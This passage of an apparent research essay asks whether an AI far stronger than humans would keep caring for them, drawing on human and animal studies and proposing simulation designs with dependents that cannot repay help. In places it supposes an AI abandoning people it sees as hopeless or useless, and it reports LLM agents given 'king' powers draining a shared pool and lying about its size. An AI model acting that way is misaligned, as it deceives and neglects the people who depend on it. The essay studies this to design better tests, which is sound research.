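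Status, or respect from others, may also affect how people use power. In two small studies, with 78 and 142 participants, *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* found that powerful people helped less if they lacked status, while status made no such difference to people without power. This fits the view that approval supports kindness even in those who could do without it. However, *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) found that power encouraged helpful behaviour that brings the helper no gain in status.

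The broad claim that power makes people callous has therefore not held up. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people often take more from others when they can do so anonymously and without penalty. Bendahan and colleagues found this twice with random assignment and real money, though only among business students in Switzerland.

Random assignment also kept the students' desire for power from affecting who received it. In a study of real officials, corruption might come from the office or from the kind of person who wanted it. The less honest students took more before anyone gained extra power, so a system that promoted such people would have had corrupt leaders even if power changed nobody. Simulations can have the same problem if agents compete for food and the most ruthless get rich, because the rich agents will then be callous whether or not wealth affects how they treat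 others. A designer can avoid this by choosing at random which agent becomes strong.

### Giving after a gain in wealth

Wealth is a form of power, though it doesn't necessarily include control over anyone. *Having less, giving more* (2010) made the well-known claim that people of lower social class are more generous. FORRT's atlas of replications has an entry of the same name, which describes two large experiments that found no evidence for the claim. Both were preregistered, meaning that their plans were published in advance. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* reported preregistered repeats of two field studies behind a similar claim, that people of high status behave less ethically. These also failed to reproduce the original results.

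The largest review, by contrast, found that people of higher class were slightly more helpful and generous. Led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, it combined 1,106 effects from 471 studies of 2.34 million people (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025). The correlation was 0.065, which accounts for less than half of one percent of the differences between people. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reported a correlation of 0.065 for public behaviour but only 0.016 for private behaviour. Reputation may therefore again explain part of the generosity.

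*Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke) reanalyses these data and argues that the small average combines two opposite effects. Richer people help relatively more when helping costs money, because they can afford it, while poorer people help relatively more when they meet the person in need, because they are more used to depending on others and see themselves as connected to them. An experiment with 958 people, which varied both the participants' resources and whether they depended on the person they could help, supported this account. If it applies to artificial agents, an agent that becomes both rich and independent could become more able to help but less inclined to.

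Giving people money and seeing what they do is more informative than comparing rich and poor people, who differ in many other ways. In a study reported in 2023 by the psychologists Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues, two wealthy donors gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries. The recipients spent over $6,400 on average on purchases that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity. Half of them had to post about their spending on Twitter and half had to keep it private, but both groups were about equally generous. This is good evidence that sudden wealth doesn't by itself make people selfish, even in private. However, much of the money went to people the recipients knew, who might return the favour one day, and $10,000 isn't enough to free anyone from needing other people's help.

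### What starts and stops care for the young

Being much stronger than a newborn doesn't by itself make an animal care for it. A female rat that has never given birth usually avoids newborn pups and may attack them. Around birth, progesterone falls while oestradiol, prolactin and oxytocin rise. These hormones act on brain areas including the medial preoptic area, in front of the hypothalamus, and the rat becomes strongly attracted to pups. Even without the hormonal changes of birth, many virgin females begin to look after pups after about a week of constant contact with them.

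A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb in the first hours after birth and then butts other lambs away, although they are just as helpless. Shepherds can get a ewe whose lamb has died to accept an orphan by dressing it in the dead lamb's skin. The ewe therefore responds to cues that normally identify her own young rather than to weakness alone, and people can redirect her care by controlling those cues.

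Parents can also withdraw care. Giant pandas often give birth to twins, but in the wild they usually raise only one. Hamsters sometimes eat part of their own litter. In a severe drought, a red kangaroo may stop producing enough milk and lose the joey in her pouch. A dormant embryo can then start to develop.

Made-up numbers can show why natural selection allows parents to abandon their young. Suppose that care raises one youngster's chance of survival by 40 percentage points, but leaves the parent with an average of 0.3 fewer surviving offspring later. The parent leaves more descendants by caring. If a drought halves the benefit to 20 points and the later loss stays the same, the parent leaves more by giving up and trying again. A parent that can't breed again has no later offspring to lose. This supports Catnee's prediction that an agent with only one possible baby won't abandon it, at least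 if the agent's learning rewards the same thing as natural selection.

Human parents sometimes withdraw care too. The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes described mothers in a very poor shantytown in north-east Brazil who withheld care from infants they thought too weak to live. A powerful AI might never face the scarcity these mothers did, but it could still give up on people if it came to see them as hopeless.

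### Why care rarely flows back to parents

In Hinton's comparison, people are the baby. But people also make and train AI, so if it outgrows them, they will in some ways be more like ageing parents. Few animals look after ageing parents. In most species, the young never meet their parents again once they are grown, and in some spiders, the young eat their mother. Even in long-lived species whose families stay together, help mostly goes from old to young. For example, killer whale mothers that have stopped breeding still share fish with their adult sons.

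Parents and children are equally related to each other, so relatedness can't explain this. Hamilton's rule, the standard account of how selection favours helping relatives, also takes into account how many extra offspring the help produces. For example, food might raise the chance of survival of either a young animal or an old one by 10 percentage points. If the young animal would go on to have two offspring, feeding it adds 0.2 offspring on average. If the old one would have only 0.1, feeding it adds 0.01. Selection therefore favours feeding the young animal twenty times as strongly, and feeding a parent that is past breeding age and no longer helps its family adds no offspring.

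Even in the exceptions, care depends on usefulness. Honeybee workers feed their queen, who is usually their mother, for as long as she lays well. When her egg-laying fails, they raise a new queen, and the old one usually dies soon afterwards. An AI that cared for people in the same way would stop when they were no longer useful.

Many people look after their ageing parents, and affection is clearly one reason. Many go on nursing a parent with advanced dementia who can no longer recognise or thank them. This is about as close as everyday life comes to care without repayment, although carers may still gain the approval of relatives and neighbours. How parents treated their children also matters. Merril Silverstein and colleagues, who followed American families for years, reported in 2002 that people who had shared more activities with their parents as children gave them more support in old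 age. Gratitude could explain this, or simply a closer bond.

The prospect of an inheritance may affect how much attention adult children give their parents, but the evidence is weaker than it first appeared. In 1985 the economists Douglas Bernheim, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers found that American parents with more wealth to leave got more visits and calls from their children, but only if the parents had at least two children who could compete for it. Maria Perozek re-examined the link in 1998 with better data on the families and found that it wasn't robust.

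Many societies also treat neglect of parents as shameful, and some have made support a legal duty, presumably because affection is not always enough. Singapore passed a law in 1995 that lets elderly parents claim maintenance from their children, and since 2013 Chinese law has required adult children who live apart from their parents to visit them often.

An AI that had become more powerful than its makers might not need an inheritance or fear legal punishment or a bad reputation. Its care for them would then have to come from something like affection or pride, and evolution has produced very few examples of either toward a parent who has nothing left to give. A parent's care for its young is a more promising model, even for an AI that people have raised. Virgin rats start looking after other rats' pups after a week together, which shows that this kind of care can extend to new recipients.

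## Building dependents that need help and cannot repay it

A simulation that tests whether a strong agent will look after the weak needs a dependent that cannot manage alone, since neglect would otherwise do it no harm. The dependent must also have nothing to give back, or self-interest could explain any help it gets. Repayment is hard to rule out because a simulation can reward the helper in ways its designer never intended.

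### What the dependent needs and why it can't get it

Food is a good need to model first because a program can track it with a single number. Suppose a dependent burns d units of energy per step, gains f units from each meal and finds g meals per step on its own. It can live without help if g × f ≥ d. Otherwise, another agent has to bring it d/f − g meals per step. With d = 0.003, f = 0.1 and g = 0, it needs a meal about every 33 steps.

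A handicap raises d or lowers f or g. A wall between the dependent and the food makes g zero, so the dependent can eat only with help. A partial handicap, such as slower movement, lets the designer increase the need gradually and see whether help increases with it, but the dependent may find a way to cope. In the language-model simulation of *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), newborn agents have so little health that they typically need food from a parent. The designer can check that a handicap makes dependents need help by running the simulation with the helping action switched off and seeing whether they still survive.

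A simulation can test whether a helper pays attention to what a dependent wants only if the dependent can't eat everything. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test worlds for groups of learning agents, includes one called Daycare, in which a child can eat only one of two kinds of fruit and is too short to reach the fruit on trees. The parent can reach and eat all the fruit but can't tell the two kinds apart, so it has to learn from the child's behaviour which kind to fetch.

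### How need shows

It is best to start by giving the helper the dependent's exact hunger level, because ignorance then can't explain a failure to help.

Signals of need in nature carry much less information. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, measured how much the begging of spotless starlings reveals about their hunger. In wild broods, a chick's posture and calls together reduced the uncertainty about how long it had gone without food by less than 5%. Begging quickly reached full intensity and then eased, so it reliably distinguished only the extremes of hunger. Biologists often treat the begging of young birds as an honest and detailed guide to hunger, but natural selection also favours chicks that demand more than their parents want to give, and part of the function of begging may be just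 to get a parent's attention.

A designer who wants realistic signals can add noise, or let several levels of hunger produce the same cry. If help then declines, it may be because the helper can't tell who is hungry. The designer can measure how much of the decline comes from bad information by also running the same agents with exact hunger readings.

### Scripts, learning and growing up

A scripted dependent follows fixed rules, so it doesn't change while the helper learns. *Melting Pot 2.0* has two scripted children for Daycare. One keeps trying to pick the fruit it can eat, even from a tree it can't reach, until the parent helps or the child has gone too long without food. The other is more independent, and looks elsewhere after a few failed attempts. A parent that spends as much time on the second child as on the first isn't responding to need.

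A dependent that learns is more lifelike, but it can learn to manipulate the helper. If the helper comes faster when the dependent is starving, the dependent may learn to leave food it could have reached by itself. Because both agents are then learning, either could cause a change in the helping rate, which is the share of times the helper gives help when a dependent needs it and the helper can provide it. It makes sense to start with a scripted dependent and use one that learns only when the experiment requires it.

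A dependent that grows up, like the baby in Hinton's mother-and-baby example, is a milder test than a permanent dependent, and it may one day repay the helper. A designer can put both kinds in the same world and visibly mark which is which. An agent that feeds the ones that will grow up and lets the others starve is helping for the sake of later repayment.

### Closing off repayment

Daycare is a poor test of care because the parent can gain reward by helping its child. If the child goes 200 steps without fruit, it has a tantrum that lasts 100 steps, and the parent gets no reward until the tantrum ends. The tantrums are meant to make the parent take the child's wellbeing into account, but they also give a completely selfish parent a reason to help. If the child finds no fruit for itself, a neglectful parent goes without reward for 100 of every 300 steps, so a selfish parent does better to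 help as long as helping takes less than a third of its time.

Repayment can take other forms too. The dependent might return food later, or third parties might favour agents they have seen helping. The helper's reward function might include the dependent's thanks. The two might share genes or a neural network. The helper's episode (one run of the simulation, from start to reset) might also end when the dependent dies.

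A designer can't be sure of anticipating every way that helping could benefit the helper. A practical safeguard is to train a selfish control, an agent with no social drive, in the same world for just as long. If the control learns to help, something in the world is rewarding it for helping, and the designer has to find and remove that reward. If it doesn't, but an agent with a social drive does, the drive probably explains the difference. The control might still never try a form of help that would benefit it. Starting it with a policy that already helps makes the check stricter, because it then only has to keep a useful habit and not discover one.

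### Infants in an evolving population

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues built a world where parents can feed their infants but get no reward for it. Up to 2,500 agents live on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, where plants sprout at random. A small neural network controls each agent and does not change during the agent's life. A newborn gets a copy of its parent's network with slight random changes, so behaviour changes only over generations, as some agents leave more descendants than others. The population never restarts during a run.

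An agent starts with 65 units of energy. It loses 0.1 units per step and another 1.0 whenever it acts, gains 20 by eating a plant, and dies when its energy falls below zero. With at least 85 units it can reproduce, which uses 30. It can also feed an agent on an adjacent square by giving it 20 of its own units. For its first 100 steps an agent is an infant and can't reproduce. An infant that acts on every step and gets no food dies after about 59 steps. An infant that takes no actions loses only 10 units in 100 steps, so these infants are vulnerable but not strictly dependent.

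Taylor-Davies and colleagues handicapped the infants in three ways. Infants got less energy from each plant, sometimes failed when they tried to eat, or sometimes failed when they tried to move. The handicaps made food more valuable to infants and left adults as they were.

The reason for this design is Hamilton's rule, under which a gene for helping relatives spreads if

r × b > c,

where c is what the helper loses in reproductive success, b is what the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1 for a clone, one half for a child with two unrelated parents, and 0 for a stranger. An infant in this world has one parent and an almost identical network, so r is about 0.98. Feeding should therefore spread as soon as a meal does the infant slightly more good than it would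 have done the parent. With two parents, the benefit would have to be more than twice the cost.

The researchers ran the world for 500,000 steps from 20 random starting points for each setting of each handicap. They estimated the benefit of feeding by comparing the lifespans of agents that did and didn't receive food as infants. Agents fed each other more where the benefit was larger. Across all runs, the benefit accounted for about a quarter of the variation in feeding (r-squared = 0.254, on a logarithmic scale). The estimate is imperfect because an infant born among many plants may get more meals from its parent and also live longer for other reasons.

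Agents also favoured their own young. Taylor-Davies and colleagues measured this as the share of meals that went to the feeder's offspring, minus the share expected if agents fed whoever was in front of them. Favouritism was stronger in runs with more feeding, with an r-squared of 0.708.

Parents could have picked out their young in two ways. They could see a marker on their own offspring, and newborns appeared on the square next to them, so the nearest infant was often theirs. In separate tests, hiding the marker weakened the link between benefit and feeding, and scattering newborns across the grid weakened it more. Much of the feeding therefore depended on a parent's own infant being close by. An agent among other agents' infants could not use closeness to pick out its own.

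Evolution does not favor feeding strangers in these simulations. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested this with simulated robots that pushed food to a wall and could keep the reward or share it among the seven others in their group. They evolved 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination of five levels of relatedness (r) and five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b). Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b. Among unrelated robots it stayed close to zero, even when the cost was a hundredth of the benefit. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots with random partners and no memory evolved to avoid helping and did it less often than they would have by accident, while robots paired with clones of themselves helped a great deal.

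A designer who trains agents by evolution should therefore expect selection to remove care for unrelated dependents when it reduces the carer's own reproduction. Taylor-Davies and colleagues' world also doesn't test the effect of power, because an adult has the same advantage over an infant throughout a run. Agents can see that another agent is an infant but not how hungry it is, so they can't direct help to the infants that need it most. And because agents don't learn during their lives, one that suddenly became rich would behave as before, and any effect of its wealth on feeding would take generations to appear. To adapt this world, a designer could surround adults with unrelated infants, let the adults see how hungry the infants are, and have the adults learn under a reward function that includes a social drive.

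### Sharing food through a mesh

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave their agents a drive of this kind. They took the idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. In the simulated cage, only the helper has access to food. At each step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which can't do anything for itself. Each agent's energy is High or Low. High energy has a 10% chance of turning Low at each step, and it then stays Low until the agent eats. The episode ends if either agent is Low for ten steps in a row.

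The helper's reward depends on homeostasis, the regulation of a body's internal state within liveable limits. The drive, D, measures how far the helper is from its ideal state, and the reward at each step is proportional to the fall in D. In the cage, the helper's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) argued that an uncoupled helper does best to eat at every step, because passing food always risks lowering its own energy.

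Homeostatic coupling is a design in which another agent's bodily need counts, with a set weight, as part of one's own. Yoshida and Man used a weight of 0.5:

D = D(helper) + 0.5 × D(partner).

A hungry partner then worsens the helper's drive, and feeding the partner is rewarding. When the helper's energy is High and the partner's is Low, passing food has a 10% chance of lowering the helper's energy and always restores the partner's. Passing is worthwhile at any weight above 0.1 if only the next step counts, so a weight of 0.5 leaves a wide margin.

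Yoshida and Man trained helpers under four conditions, which separate seeing a need from being coupled to it.

| Condition | Helper observes the partner's need | Partner's need counts in the helper's drive | Behaviour in the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, without knowing when the partner needs it |
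| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food mainly when the partner is Low |

The next environment was a row of five squares, with food at one end and the partner trapped at the other, so the helper had to carry each meal across. Both agents burned 0.003 units of energy per step and gained 0.1 from a meal. The ideal level was 0, and the episode ended if either agent went below −1 or above 1, so a helper could also kill its partner by overfeeding it. Looking after both was not hard, because a round trip with one meal for each agent took 12 steps, and each needed a meal only every 33 steps.

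In one version of the grid, the helper couldn't read its partner's energy directly. Each agent had a simulated facial expression, a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The helper learned how its own expressions related to its own energy, then used this to estimate its partner's energy from its partner's expressions. Helpers that saw the expressions but had no coupling kept both agents alive for an average of 356 steps. Coupled helpers averaged 2,147 steps with no other information about their partner's state and 2,625 when they could also see the expressions. A partner that starts at the ideal energy level and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps, so the uncoupled helpers did little better than if their partners had never eaten.

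This inference works because both agents have the same kind of body. A strong agent with a different body might misread its dependents, which a designer could test by giving the dependents different expressions from the strong agent's. The readings may also matter less than they seem to. Coupled helpers with an untrained decoder and no other access to their partners' states still kept both agents alive for 1,628 steps on average, give or take about 800. Yoshida and Man had not expected this and called for further experiments.

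It is not very surprising that seeing need did not produce help, because nothing in an uncoupled helper's reward depends on the partner apart from the end of the episode. The experiment mainly confirms that the agents learned what their reward functions favoured. That is still useful, because it means that better information about people's needs won't by itself make an indifferent agent help them. But in both the cage and the grid, the helper starts with an advantage over its partner that never grows, so these worlds can't show how a growing power gap affects a coupled agent.

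In Yoshida and Man's third world, an open field, both agents can move, gather food and pass it to each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and needs its partner to rescue it. While both can move, each agent also has a 0.0005 probability per step of an accident that leaves it in this state. Either agent may need rescuing, so help can be repaid.

That repayment is worth little, though, to an agent with the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used. Each agent has an accident about once in 2,000 steps, so the prospect of a rescue in return is worth roughly a twentieth of a rescue now. Both agents also ran on the same network, so training that made one more likely to help also made its possible rescuer more likely to help. The uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help, so the prospect of rescue and the shared network were not enough without coupling. A cleaner version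 of the experiment would make one agent immune to accidents and give each agent its own network.

### When a death ends the episode

All three of Yoshida and Man's worlds reset when either agent fails, which can give a helper a selfish reason to keep its dependent alive. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for itself and has a discount factor of 0.99. Its future rewards are worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, and it loses them all if the dependent's death ends the episode, so it would give up almost 100 points to prevent that even without sympathy. If it instead loses 1 point per step, it avoids losing 100 points when the dependent dies. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tasks that expose the same kind of bias. When an algorithm assigns a value of zero to the end of an episode, the agent may prolong episodes or end them early, depending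 on whether its rewards are positive or negative.

The incentive was probably weak in Yoshida and Man's experiments, because they rewarded changes in the drive. Adding up the discounted rewards from any moment onwards gives

β × (D now − weighted average of future D),

where β is a scaling constant. For an uncoupled helper close to its ideal state, D is near zero and can hardly improve, so the end of the episode costs it almost nothing. This fits the result that uncoupled helpers let their partners die. In a world that paid agents for every step they stayed alive, the same rule could produce very attentive helpers with no concern for anyone.

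Removing the tie requires the helper's episode to continue after the dependent dies, up to the same time limit as before. The learning algorithm also has to treat that time limit correctly. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments, distinguishes termination, after which there is no more reward to earn, from truncation, when the episode runs out of time. After a truncation, the algorithm should add an estimate of the reward the agent would have gone on to earn, a method tested in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

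The designer also has to decide what a dead dependent adds to the helper's drive. In the grid, a partner at −1 adds 0.5 to the drive, which lowers the helper's reward by 50 points at the scale that Yoshida and Man used. Feeding the partner back to the ideal level would recover those 50 points. But if its need disappears from the equation when the partner dies, the drive falls by 0.5 and the helper gets the same 50 points for letting it die. Replacing the dead partner with a new, well-fed one has the same effect. Keeping the dead partner's need at its final value avoids rewarding the death, because the helper never recovers the loss.

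Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built a smaller version of Yoshida and Man's experiment in which the partner's death doesn't end the helper's episode. The agents don't learn. A hand-built planner looks several steps ahead and picks the actions predicted to give the helper the best internal state. As in the earlier experiment, seeing the partner's need made no difference, but coupling did. In a corridor where the helper had to fetch food and carry it past a hazard, a coupled helper delivered it at step 9. Helping left it with 0.605 units of energy instead of 0.745, and left its partner with 0.27 instead of 0.02. When Sanyal replaced the reading of the partner's energy with a wrong one, the helping stopped. Coupling can therefore produce help even when the helper can outlive its partner, at least in a simple planner.

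The coupling weight needed to produce helping varies widely between worlds. In a one-step choice between eating and passing, Sanyal's helper switched to passing only at a weight of about 0.91, so the 0.5 that was ample in Yoshida and Man's cage would have been too small. In the corridor, 0.25 was enough when both agents burned energy slowly. When they burned it faster and gained less from food, the helper didn't help at any weight up to 1. Sanyal attributes this to metabolic demands and the time available. Rescue may have been impossible, in which case those trials don't count against the helper. A designer can check by testing whether a script that always tries to help succeeds.

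### Dependents that never repay and dependents that bite

In 2026 a self-described layperson proposed on an online forum that AI should train among beings that can never return its help. According to the post, cooperation training mostly teaches agents reciprocity, which breaks down when the other party can't return the favour, and people couldn't return a superintelligence's favours. The post suggests two extreme companions for simulated social training, a silent turtle that can give nothing back and a fierce Chihuahua that responds with hostility. It contains no experiment, but its reasoning is consistent with the mathematics of reciprocity.

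The turtle describes the partner in Yoshida and Man's cage well, but the Chihuahua adds a new consideration. A dependent that visibly thrives when fed may reward a helper that likes approval. If the helper feeds a grateful dependent but neglects a hostile one with the same need, it was probably helping largely for approval. The hostile case is realistic because some of the people who would depend on a powerful AI would surely resent it.

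If a hostile dependent's bites do real damage, an agent that keeps away is only protecting itself, and the experiment measures how much harm the agent will tolerate. If the dependent stops biting once fed, the helper benefits from feeding it. The dependent should therefore bite equally often whether or not it is fed, and its bites should be mild enough that the helper can stay without serious harm. A silent dependent with the same needs provides the comparison.

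An agent trained among turtles and Chihuahuas may learn only to feed those animals. Researchers can find out whether its care extends to other dependents by leaving some kinds out of training and introducing them only in the test.

### A checklist for the dependent

- With the helping action switched off, the dependent dies.
- A scripted helper can keep both itself and the dependent alive.
- In at least one version, the helper observes the need exactly. In another it gets false readings, and its help should then stop following the dependent's real need.
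- The dependent can get too much of something as well as too little, or the wrong thing.
- A selfish agent doesn't learn to help, and gives up helping if it starts with the habit.
- The helper and the dependent have no common ancestry and no common network.
- When the dependent dies, the helper's episode continues and its reward doesn't improve.
- The dependent follows a script unless the experiment requires it to learn.
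- If some dependents grow up, the designer reports the help they get separately from the help that permanent dependents get.
- Some dependents never respond to help, and some are hostile whatever the helper does.
- The price of helping is known and adjustable.
- If the dependent learns, the designer has considered whether it could itself deserve moral concern.

The last item may apply even to a small program on a grid. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that such programs have a very small but nonzero ethical importance, because the way they learn has striking parallels with reward and punishment in animal brains. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) sets out an argument that any being capable of conscious suffering is owed some moral consideration. It also raises the problem of how to count the AI systems at risk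 and weigh their suffering against that of people and animals.

Nobody has shown that agents like these feel anything, but the experiments deliberately and repeatedly make dependents go hungry, and a dependent that learns would be trained on that hunger. Scripting the dependent largely avoids the risk that it suffers, and usually makes the results easier to interpret. That risk remains for the helper, which has to learn and, in a coupled design, gets a worse reward whenever its dependent goes hungry.

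## Widening the power gap and setting the price of care

Once a simulation has a dependent that needs help and can't repay it, the designer has to decide how the other agent becomes stronger. "Ten times as powerful" could mean that it has ten times as much food, gathers food ten times as fast, or usually wins fights it used to lose. The price of care is what the helper gives up by helping. These changes affect it differently, and some lower it. An agent whose social drive never changes can therefore seem to become kinder or more callous, depending on which kind of power it gains.

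### Kinds of power

| Kind of power | How to state the gap | Side effect to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Stored resources | Ratio of the two stores | A gift of fixed size becomes a smaller share of the store |
| Productivity | Ratio of earnings per step | Time spent helping costs more, and a fixed fine matters less |
| Speed | The strong agent's actions for each action of the weak one | The strong agent plans less far ahead |
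| Information | Share of the world that each agent can see | The weak find it harder to notice neglect |
| Force | Share of fights won, or the payoff from fighting | Taking becomes an alternative to earning |
| Leaving and punishing | What the weak can make the strong lose, as a share of its reward | The strong agent loses a selfish reason to behave well |

Speed is the easiest kind of power to get wrong. If an agent comes to act ten times for each action of its dependent, it still needs the same number of actions to carry a meal, so the dependent gets the meal sooner. But if the agent has to wait while the dependent eats, and eating takes two of the dependent's actions, the wait takes 20 of the agent's actions, up from 2 when both acted at the same speed.

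The discount factor causes a less visible problem. With a γ of 0.99 per action, a reward 100 actions away counts for 37% of its value. After the change in speed, the same reward is 1,000 actions away and counts for less than a hundredth of one percent. The agent would then hardly respond to the prospect of its dependent starving, but only because it had become short-sighted. The designer can prevent this by raising γ to about 0.999.

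As the last row of the table shows, a designer can widen the gap without changing the strong agent, by taking away the weak agent's ability to leave or to punish. The strong agent's growth can have the same effect by accident. A 20-point fine takes a fifth of its reward when it earns 100 points a day, but only a fiftieth when it earns 1,000. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, includes this effect in a mathematical model of bargaining between people and AI. The more the AI can produce, the less any given loss that people can impose on it matters. To study productivity alone, a designer has to raise the fines in proportion to the strong agent's reward.

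Agents can also develop a power gap on their own. The learning agents in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) settled into stable pecking orders, but which agent ranked highest varied from trial to trial and seemed arbitrary. It is therefore worth checking which agents already defer to which before making one stronger.

### Why to change one thing at a time

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave agents extra powers in stages. Four agents, all running on the same language model, shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled after each round, up to the original $120, and the pool collapsed if they left less than $12. In the first version the agents were equals, and each could take up to $30 a round. In the second, one of them was a "boss" who moved last and saw what the others had taken. A "king" could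 also take everything that was left. In the final version the king told the others the size of the pool and could lie about it.

Across six of the eleven models, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in 90% of runs among equals, 47% with a boss, 23% with a king and 13% with a king who could lie. The models failed at different points. With GPT-5, the pool survived every run under a boss and none under a king. With GPT-4o-mini, it survived every run among equals and none under a boss. With GPT-4o, it always survived under an honest king but failed in two of five runs when the king could lie. If Borah had tested only the last version, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini would have looked equally bad. The boss gained two powers at once, the last move and a view of the others' choices, so the results can't show which of them made the pool fail more often. Five runs per model in each version are also too few for small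 differences to mean much.

Different kinds of power can interact, so testing each one alone is not enough. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) asked 550 people to play in pairs. In every round, both players received units and chose how many to put into a shared fund. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by that player's productivity and split the total evenly. Pairs contributed about 70% of their units when the players were equal, and about as much when only their productivity differed. They contributed less when one player received 36 units and the other 12. This drop disappeared when the richer player was also the more productive one, but contributions fell to about 55% when the richer player was less productive.

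So adding up the separate effects of wealth and productivity would have wrongly predicted the result for players who had both. The effect of unequal wealth also depended on the task. When another 554 people played a version in which the fund paid out only if contributions reached a threshold, unequal wealth reduced the total payoff whichever player was richer. *The ecology of wealth inequality in animal societies* describes a rough pattern across many studies, in which unequal resources usually reduce cooperation while unequal social influence can increase it.

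Six kinds of power, each either equal or unequal, give 64 possible combinations. A designer can start with 22 of them: one with everything equal, six with one kind unequal, and 15 with two kinds unequal. Larger combinations are worth testing once the effects of these smaller ones are clear.

### Sudden, gradual and self-reinforcing growth

If the agent becomes strong all at once, the worlds before and after differ only in its strength, which makes them easy to compare. The agent's old habits carry over at first, so the designer has to record its first actions after the change separately from its later ones.

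Gradual growth makes it easier to see how large a gap has to be before help stops. An agent whose productivity rises by 2% per episode becomes ten times as productive after 117 episodes. But habit can keep the agent helping after the payoffs stop favouring help. One way to correct for this is to reverse the growth afterwards. If help stops at a gap of 4 on the way up and resumes at a gap of 2 on the way down, the true threshold is probably between the two. If help never resumes, the agent may have stopped trying it. The designer can then force a few helpful actions to see whether the agent starts helping again.

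The designer sets how fast the agent grows in both of these schedules, whereas in self-reinforcing growth the rate depends on the agent's own choices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this might happen among AI agents doing business with one another, in which the more capable ones strike better deals, buy computing power with the proceeds and become more capable still. Reputation can build up in the same way, because agents with a good name attract more business, which gives them more chances to improve it.

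This increases what an agent gives up by helping. If a store grows by 5% per step, giving away a unit today leaves the helper with about 11.5 fewer units after 50 steps. It also affects which agents become strong, since those that give less grow faster. In a related result about populations of AI systems, Mohseni proves that if variants that keep more resources spread faster, alignment with people lasts only as long as something reliably penalises the misaligned variants.

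A designer can test how much slower growth discourages helping by recording one agent's growth and giving a second agent exactly the same growth, whatever it does. If the first agent stopped helping but the second continues, the first probably stopped because helping slowed its growth.

Self-reinforcing growth doesn't always favour the selfish. In *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation* (2026), the payoff from each interaction depended on the wealth of the poorer partner. Frequent cooperators became richer than agents that seldom cooperated, and under some conditions cooperation spread as a result. But a rich agent in that model has a selfish reason to want prosperous partners, because it would gain almost nothing from dealing with a very poor dependent.

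### An illustration: cheaper gifts and dearer time

This example uses invented numbers to show how the same drive can look robust under one kind of growth and fail under another. An agent puts a weight of 0.5 on its dependent's welfare, and its help raises that welfare by 10 points. Helping therefore adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 points to the agent's total reward, so it helps as long as it gives up less than 5 points of its own by doing so.

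Suppose first that the agent grows rich, and that its own reward is the natural logarithm of its store. With a logarithm, each extra unit is worth less to an agent that already has a lot. Giving away 1 unit then costs

ln 10 − ln 9 = 0.105 from a store of 10, and
ln 100 − ln 99 = 0.010 from a store of 100.

The gift now requires a tenth of the sacrifice. This agent would have given in either case, but an agent with a weight of only 0.005 would refuse when it had 10 units and give when it had 100. That second agent would seem to have grown kinder, although it cared no more than before.

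Now suppose that the agent grows more productive instead, and that each unit it earns is worth 1 point however many it has. Helping takes 2 steps. If the agent earns e points per step, it gives up 2e points, so it helps only while

2e < 5, which means e < 2.5.

With a care weight of 0.5, the agent helps when it earns 1 point per step. When it earns 10 points per step, helping would lose it 20 points, so it stops, and it would need a weight above 2 to continue. A researcher who ran only the 10-point version might conclude that power had corrupted the agent, and one who ran only the 1-point version might conclude that its care was safe at any level of power, although the weight was the same in both.

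If wealth and productivity grow together, their effects can cancel out. Suppose again that the agent's own reward is the logarithm of its store, and that the store always equals 100 steps' earnings. Two steps of lost earnings are then 2% of the store, so helping lowers the agent's reward by about 0.02 points whether it earns 1 unit per step or 10. An experiment that raised both at once would show no effect of power, even though greater wealth alone would cut the loss to roughly a tenth and higher productivity alone would multiply it by roughly nine.

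Because of the logarithm, the strong agent loses fewer points by giving away 1 unit as its store grows. If every unit were worth 1 point, it would lose 1 point whether its store held 10 units or 100. A designer who chooses a logarithm is assuming that the strong agent will become easier to satisfy as it gets richer.

That may be wrong for advanced AI. Mohseni assumes the opposite, that as an AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to it compared with what the unit is worth to people. In the model, the AI gives a weight of α to people's welfare and 1 − α to its own goals. In a simplified version, if a unit is worth k times as much to the AI's goals as it is to people, the AI gives it up only if

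α ≥ (1 − α) × k, which simplifies to α ≥ k/(1 + k).

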